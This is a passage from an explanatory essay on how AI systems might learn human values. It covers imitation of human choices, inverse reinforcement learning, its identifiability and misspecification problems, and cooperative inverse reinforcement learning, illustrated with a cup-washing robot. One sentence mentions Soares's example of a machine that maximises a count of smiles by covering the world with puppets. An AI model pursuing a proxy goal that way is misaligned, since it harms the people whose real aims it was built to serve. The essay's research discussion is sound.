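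Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur act alone, with better results. In a two-machine game called the horizon task, it earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not adjust to how many choices remained. Part of the disagreement arises because an agent can match people's average earnings while behaving differently. The two groups also measured exploration differently.

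According to *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, and it beats specialised models even without a description of the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers took the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four.

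That last result is weaker than it sounds. Centaur's task was to predict people's choices, and the record it was given showed that they did not always choose J, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction to always choose J. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions, so it was using them. But reliance on habit is still a worry for anyone who wants to copy values. An agent that predicts its owner will wash the next cup because she washed the last three has learned nothing about why she washes cups, and its prediction may be wrong when the next cup is her grandmother's.

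*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a general form of this complaint, describing Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether matching people's behaviour is evidence of shared mechanisms. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, just as AlphaFold usefully predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. This is a fair defence of imitation in familiar situations, where the right action is enough, but in a new situation the agent needs some basis for extending what it has learned.

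### Mistakes, missing examples and missing aims

An imitator copies mistakes along with everything else. If it were trained on the choices of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, it would choose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. It cannot treat this as an error, because its only standard is what people did. An imitator of Tversky's car buyer would likewise accept one extra after another.

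Copying also gives an agent little guidance in situations where people have not acted. Designers might want a robot to handle objects too hot for human hands, but there are no recordings of people doing that. *What is narrow value learning?*, an essay on training systems for limited tasks, uses this as an example of work that people could teach by judging behaviour instead of demonstrating it. A comment on the essay describes another failure. Suppose a person does each of two things half the time, and the agent can predict the details of only the first. Half the time, a cloned policy will still attempt the second and do it badly. An agent that had learned the person's aim could always do the first instead.

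Some imitators have trouble even when both actions are easy, because the form of their output matters as well as the data. The racing policy in the DAgger experiment produced a single steering value fitted by least squares. If a teacher passes an obstacle on the left half the time (−1) and on the right half the time (+1), the best-fitting value is 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. A policy that gives each action a probability avoids this.

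Having no aim also makes an imitator safer. Unlike the machine in Soares's example of the smiling puppets, it has no count to maximise, and the human behaviour it copies does not include covering the world with puppets. It can still reach strange states through accumulated errors, but it does not search for them. This is perhaps the best reason to prefer imitation for a very capable agent, as long as human performance is good enough.

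### Whether an imitator can surpass its teacher

*What is narrow value learning?* holds that imitation limits an AI system to its supervisor's performance. This is true by definition for a perfect copy of one person. But designers can use a copy in ways that are not available to the person, and two of these can raise performance.

One way an agent can do better than the person it copies is to remove her random slips. An agent that copies how often the owner takes each action at the sink, washing 67% of the time, waiting 24% and asking 9%, has prospects worth about 9.46. An agent that also learns only from her, but always takes her most common action, washes every time and gets 10.

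Pooling many teachers can help in the same way. If 25 people each pick the better of two actions 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time, but this falls to about 15% if each person is right only 40% of the time. Pooling therefore improves on individuals where their errors are scattered and does worse where most of them share the same error, as most of the students did when they overpriced the riskier bets. It also helps only if the agent acts on the majority view. Centaur instead aims to reproduce the whole spread of human choices, and it shows no clear gain from its 60,000 teachers. Its score of 54.1 in the horizon task was statistically equivalent to the human 52.8, within a margin of three points.

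Centaur has accidentally exceeded people in some ways. Science (2025) reports that critics complain it recalls too many digits and reacts at superhuman speed. A machine's memory and speed differ from a person's, and training on human choices did not fully hide the difference. This is a defect for a psychologist, and while a designer might welcome it, they cannot be sure that the next departure from human behaviour will be an improvement.

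The other method is to search. If an imitator succeeds at a hard task in 30% of attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. An agent can also chain imitated steps together and look further ahead than any person would. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is the best-known case. It first learned to predict moves in recorded human games, then improved by playing against itself and searching through possible continuations. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

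Search helps only if there is a way to distinguish good results from bad ones. In Go, the rules determine who has won. In the kitchen, an agent that simulates ten ways of washing a cup needs a way to rank a clean cup above a broken one, and recordings of an owner who never breaks anything do not contain that comparison. The designers would have to supply the reward function themselves or infer it from what the owner does.

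## Inferring a person's goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function behind a person's behaviour, which imitation leaves out. If designers could learn the cup owner's rewards by watching her at the sink, a clumsy robot could work out when to ask for help, and she would not have to rate anything.

### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a person's behaviour. They begin with the easiest case, in which the person always acts for the best and the designers know her complete policy, her discount factor and where each action leads. The designers can then test any proposed rewards:

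1. Give every state a reward.
2. Calculate the value of each state, supposing that she goes on acting as she does now.
3. Check that her action in each state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives this test from the Bellman equation. The reward for a person's current state does not depend on what she does next, so one action can be better than another only because of the value of what follows.

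Suppose the owner in the one-cup kitchen always carries the cup to the sink and washes it. If carrying and waiting earn nothing, we can infer only that her reward for washing is at least zero and at least as large as her reward for asking. These conditions are similar to those in the driving test for values. Rewards of 10 for washing and 8 for asking meet them, but so do 10 and −50, or 1 and 1. A broken cup can have any reward, because none of her actions breaks one.

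Rewards of 0 for everything also fit the person's behaviour, in this kitchen and in every other task. Each state then has a value of 0, so no action leads to a better state than any other, and whatever the person does counts as optimal.

Ng and Russell therefore added two rules of thumb for choosing among the rewards that pass. As The Gradient explains, one is to choose rewards that make the person's action much better than the next best one, within a limit on the size of the rewards. The other is to choose small rewards, with as many as possible equal to zero. These rules exclude the zero solution but can still lead to a bad choice. With a limit of 10 and a slight preference for small rewards, they give the owner a reward of 10 for washing and 0 for asking. Her next best action is waiting, which is worth 9, so a reward for asking would not widen any gap. They also give a reward of 0 for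 a broken cup. A robot that breaks half its cups would then value washing at 5 and asking at 0, so it would wash, although by her true rewards it should ask.

### Matching her results without knowing her rewards

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform well without identifying the right reward function. They remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then:

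value = sum of (weight of each feature × how often it occurs, with later occurrences discounted)

If an agent produces every feature as often as the expert does, it earns the same total reward whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a random policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the largest margin. It then finds the best policy for those weights and looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage, at which point some mixture of the policies nearly matches her.

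This helps with the size premise, because the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Suppose there are 20 features, the discount factor is 0.9, and the designers will accept a shortfall of up to 10% of the largest possible total. By Abbeel and Ng's formula, about 27,000 demonstrations are enough to stay within that shortfall with 95% certainty. This figure is a cautious upper limit. Adding a 21st feature would raise it by only about 6%, but would double the size of the table of states.

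The guarantee assumes that the agent can do what the expert does. In the kitchen, the owner produces one cup washed by her own hand, none washed by others and none broken. A robot that breaks half the cups it washes cannot match this. If it washes, it produces on average half a clean cup and half a broken one. If it asks someone else to wash, it produces one cup washed by another. By Abbeel and Ng's distance measure, washing is 0.71 from her record and asking is 1.41, so the robot would keep washing and breaking cups. Like an imitator, it has a record of what she achieves but no information about which of her results matter most.

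### Learning from how often she slips

A probabilistic version of the method uses a person's mistakes, which show how strongly she prefers one option to another. It assumes that people follow the logit rule and looks for the rewards that make their observed choices most likely.

The calculation depends on a number called the strength, which multiplies every value in the logit rule and measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the owner washes the cup 88% of the time and otherwise asks, the strength times the difference in value is 2. Her choices determine only this product, so washing could be better by 2 with a strength of 1, or by 1 with a strength of 2.

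If the strength never changes, this hardly matters, because halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But suppose the owner is tired in the evening, with a strength of 1, and alert in the morning, with a strength of 2. She picks washing over asking 88% of the time in the evening, and tea over coffee 88% of the time in the morning. An agent that assumes the strength is constant would conclude that both preferences matter equally to her, when her preference for washing over asking matters twice as much.

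Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that designers could recover a person's rewards up to a constant by watching her act under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. To do this, they would need to know a choice rule of this kind, which describes how she turns her rewards into actions. For example, they could watch the owner in a kitchen where half of all cups break in the sink. If they knew her choice rule and she asked for help there, they would learn something about how bad she thinks a broken cup is.

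### The same behaviour, opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) examines what designers could infer about a person's goals if they did not know how that person turns goals into behaviour. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Designers see only the resulting policy and have to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

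Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy. More observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the designers know the person's policy perfectly. A helper that relies on such an inference also has no protection against disaster, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

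When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this preference does not work for inferring a person's goals from behaviour. The table shows five explanations for why an owner always carries her cup to the sink and washes it.

| How she turns rewards into actions | Her rewards | What a robot maximising these rewards would do |
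|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Copy her |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Avoid doing what she does |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed routine | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Plans ahead for the highest total | 10 for washing, 8 for asking, −10 for a broken cup | Wash or ask, depending on its skill |
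| Plans ahead for the lowest total | −10 for washing, −8 for asking, 10 for a broken cup | Break cups |

Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner in any correct explanation on its rewards reproduces the person's policy, so the explanation cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The first three explanations add only a few lines of code to that description, so they are always among the simplest.

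The last explanation reverses the sign of the true rewards and makes the planner seek the lowest total instead of the highest. The two reversals cancel out, so the owner would behave the same way in any possible kitchen. They also add very little to the program. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer an explanation in which the owner wants clean cups over one in which the owner wants broken cups but plans as badly as possible.

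These results hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and that constant can matter. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's chances for each extra bit of program. If the two reversals added ten bits, the true explanation would be about 1,000 times as likely as its opposite. But that advantage would come from the choice of language, and a language built around finding minimums could make the opposite explanation more likely.

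The comparison with the first three explanations depends on how complicated the true explanation is. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that an accurate account of a person's rewards and biases needs much more information than her behaviour alone. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state the size of each effect, and people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. If it is right, a preference for simplicity would count heavily against the true explanation.

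### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that designers need normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they routinely judge each other irrational and often agree in those judgments.

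In the kitchen example, the designers can rule out the second, third and fifth explanations in the table if they make the modest assumption that the owner thinks a clean cup is better than a broken one. To rule out the first, they could assume that she cares about what happens to the cup and not only about her own movements. They still would not know how bad a broken cup is to her. They could ask her, but then they would be collecting evaluations again, though far fewer than direct transfer needs.

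Several researchers accept that assumptions are necessary and try to choose good ones. Mindermann and Armstrong cite Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another method starts with a planner that is rational apart from random slips, then adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes. De Font-Reaulx recommends using existing knowledge about the person. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Given that Ben hates anchovies, an agent can infer that he probably made a mistake.

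These replies seem sufficient for ordinary cases. Nobody seriously believes that the owner wants her cups broken, and a designer can safely assume that she doesn't. The theorem matters more where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. If the owner leaves her cup in the sink every night and washes it the next morning, she may be putting off a chore or enjoying a quiet evening. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but a helpful robot would wash the cup in the first and leave her alone in the second.

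### When the model of her choices is wrong

Most practical methods assume either that people choose the best action for their goals or that their errors follow a simple random pattern, such as the logit rule. But real errors are often systematic. If the owner puts off washing up and regrets it every morning, a robot that expects random errors will not recognise the delay as a mistake and will infer that she likes having a dirty cup in the sink.

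Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a person's behaviour may depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards become wrong. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they find that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in those rewards. This is a mathematical result about what can happen, so it does not show how large the errors usually are with real people.

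*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor. The kitchen shows how such an error can matter. Suppose the owner washes 67% of the time, waits 24% and asks 9%. At a strength of 1, these shares mean that washing is better than waiting by 1 and better than asking by 2. Waiting is worth the discount factor times the value of washing, so the designers can work out the size of both rewards:

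| Discount factor the designers assume | Inferred reward for washing | Inferred reward for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 10 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 |

Suppose a robot breaks 30% of the cups it washes and counts a broken cup as 0, because the owner never breaks one. With the correct discount factor, it values washing at 7 and asking at 8, so it asks. With the wrong one, it values washing at 3.5 and asking at 3, so it washes. The designers' model of the owner's choices fits her behaviour perfectly in both cases, so they could not detect the error from the data.

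The same work proves a similar result for mistakes about where actions lead. For example, an owner with unsteady hands might always ask for help because she would break half the cups she washed. Designers who think her hands are steady will conclude that she prefers to have other people wash the cups. Their robot will then ask for help every time, even if it never breaks anything. Designers who know about her hands still learn only about the average reward from washing. That average is 0 if a clean cup is worth 10 and a broken one −10, but it is also 0 if a clean cup is worth −10 and a broken one 10.

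### A robot that knows it does not know

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot should not simply adopt the goals it infers. For example, a robot that watches people in the morning may correctly infer that they want coffee, but it should then want them to have coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats inferring a person's goals as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it watches her act. Both players gain when the robot understands her better, which gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

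Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does her task as efficiently as possible, so it does not allow for teaching. Making coffee quickly while a robot watches is a poor way to teach the robot. A good teacher would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the heat.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best way to act can differ from the best way to teach. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values each paperclip at 0.49 and each staple at 0.51.

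| What she makes | Her own reward | What the robot then makes | Reward from the robot's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 but gains 4.1, because the robot learns that she likes both almost equally. A robot that expected efficient behaviour would misread her slightly, taking one of each to mean that she has no preference.

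Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid, where some areas were more rewarding than others. Using 500 random reward functions, they compared an efficient expert's demonstrations with ones that an algorithm designed to be informative. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that area was. The informative route also visited another good area. Robots that learned from informative routes did significantly better on all three measures. Robots did best when they expected a moderate amount of error in the demonstrations. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between reward functions with the same best route.

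No people took part in that experiment, but other work suggests that people do teach in this way. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people to move through a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while others earned one if a partner who saw their route could tell where the goal was. In trials with two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people entered the goal from the side that best distinguished it from the others. People showing the goal to a partner did so an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

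In a second experiment with 60 people, the grid had tiles in three colours, and stepping on each colour could be safe or lose points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were teaching took detours across every safe colour, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and walked in loops where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues report that a standard learning algorithm inferred the rewards better from the teaching demonstrations, although it was based on the assumption that people were only doing the task.

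A teacher's detours could still mislead a robot in a less restricted setting. The grid's designers allowed only harmless or bad coloured tiles. A robot that considered that tiles could also be pleasant might conclude that a teacher who kept walking over the orange ones enjoyed them.

A larger limitation for anyone who wants to copy a person's values is that the cooperative game assumes the person knows her reward function from the start and that it never changes. An owner who cannot decide whether to mend her grandmother's cup lacks this knowledge, so she cannot convey it, however willing she is to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the best pair of strategies requires the two players to coordinate in advance, and nobody can program a person to do that.

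### Values that never show in behaviour

Even a patient teacher can demonstrate only a small share of what she cares about. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem, and his solution is to infer values from other values. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, whereas a person would infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and could then predict her attitude to many other things.

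He calculates the value of an outcome from its consequences:

value of an outcome = its value in itself + the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes

Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about the injection itself, vaccination is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to her. An agent that doesn't know how bad the flu is for her can work backwards from her choice. If it knows that the discomfort of the injection is worth −2 to her and sees her get vaccinated, it can infer that the flu is worse than −33. This inference depends on her beliefs. If she thought vaccination lowered her risk by only one percentage point, the flu would have to be worse than −200.

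The agent therefore needs a model of what she believes as well as what she wants, since what she wants can depend on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. An agent could help him get cigarettes, which he wants, or help him avoid them, which he would want if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which it should do.

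He defines a value as how a person would judge an outcome if she encountered it, so people can have values about things they have never considered. This works well for scorpions in the bedroom but less well for the grandmother's cup, because the owner might judge the mended cup differently depending on who showed it to her and what she had just been thinking about. The formula would still return a number if somebody had already decided how much she values whole cups in general and this cup in particular.

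In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate what a value such as safety means in a particular setting from how much weight each person gives it. A single reward function mixes the two together. They represent the meaning of each value as a separate reward. The designers begin with a list of relevant values, and the system learns the meanings and weights from demonstrations and from comparisons between stretches of behaviour.

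In the kitchen, two people could agree that breaking a cup is wasteful and that leaving it dirty is unhygienic, but give different weights to waste and hygiene. A robot could then learn once what counts as wasteful or unhygienic and adjust the weights for each person, instead of averaging everyone's preferences. It could also explain its choices in terms its owner recognises.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried the approach in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the second, the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. If the fastest road is usually also the safest, a driver who takes it shows little about whether she cares more about speed or safety. The model also combines values by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding the results. It will assign these weights even to someone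 who has none because she has no settled view about how to trade hygiene against waste.

### Deciding when the robot has seen enough

A robot could also check whether it has seen enough behaviour to act on its conclusions, using a test proposed in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024). Unlike the driving test for values, this test does not need a person who can state her reward function, because the robot considers many that could explain the demonstrations and gives each a probability.

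For each possible reward function, the robot calculates its regret, meaning how far its policy falls short of the best one. Trinh and colleagues scale this so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than acting at random. In the one-cup kitchen, for example, a steady-handed robot at the sink that always asks for help has a regret of 1.4, because random actions do better. The robot has enough demonstrations when it is, for instance, 95% confident that its regret is below a limit the designers set.

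Suppose a steady robot thinks it equally likely that the owner prefers washing to asking by 2 or the reverse. If it assumes a strength of 1, each time she washes makes the first possibility 7.4 times as likely relative to the second. The robot is 88% confident after one demonstration and 98% confident after two, so two are enough. If it assumed a strength of 2, which means she errs less often, it would be 98% confident after only one. How often the robot assumes she errs therefore determines when it stops learning.

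A robot's abilities also affect what it needs to know. A robot that breaks 15% of cups should ask for help if the owner values a broken cup below about −3.3, and otherwise wash the cups itself. It cannot learn that value by watching her, because she never breaks anything. If it started with real uncertainty about the value, it would correctly report that her demonstrations are insufficient, however many it had seen. A simpler rule, such as stopping when new demonstrations no longer change the robot's policy, would let it stop watching too early.

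In a simulated grid with 25 squares and four features, the robot's upper estimate of its regret fell close to 0 within five or six demonstrations, and the estimate was almost always correct. The simulated demonstrations were optimal, which favours the method. Trinh and colleagues also ran a study with people and report that robots reached the performance users wanted without perfect demonstrations. But the robot calculates its confidence using only the reward functions and the choice rule it started with. If all of them are wrong, it can be 95% confident and mistaken, and Skalse and Abate's results suggest that a small mistake in the choice rule could be enough to cause this.

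### Where the gaps and contradictions go

These methods infer reward functions that are complete and consistent, but people's choices are often neither, so the planner has to account for the difference. For example, the choices of Tversky's participant ran in a circle. Under the logit rule, his choices between neighbouring gambles imply that he would pick the first gamble over the fifth more than 99% of the time, but he did so 15% of the time.

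Designers can attribute this contradiction to his planner, the model of how he acts on his values, rather than to the values themselves. If the planner ignores small differences in the chance of winning, his preference for the fifth gamble over the first is genuine and his choices between neighbouring gambles are mistakes. If it overreacts to large differences, the choices between neighbours are the genuine ones. Both explanations fit, and Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that designers cannot tell from his choices alone which is right.

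Inferring goals from behaviour still has advantages over a table of ratings. Designers must state which choices they count as mistakes, and the person can tell them if she disagrees. They can also test a proposed bias on other people, but a contradictory rating in one person's table gives them nothing to test.

Gaps in a person's preferences are harder to copy. Suppose that, when forced to choose, the owner mends her grandmother's cup about half the time, with or without a brighter glaze. The logit rule infers that she values each mended cup the same as the unmended one, and so values the two mended cups equally. But she clearly prefers the one with the brighter glaze, so the method has to treat part of her indecision as error.

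A robot that keeps several possible reward functions seems better suited to her. It could give equal probability to one that favours mending the cup and another that favours, just as strongly, leaving it cracked. It then has a reason to ask her while it still can. But the probabilities represent the robot's ignorance of her ranking, and it would keep looking for an answer that she doesn't have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot can learn nothing more, it should act on the average of its possible reward functions. Here the two options score equally on that average, so the robot would again mend the cup because of the brighter glaze.
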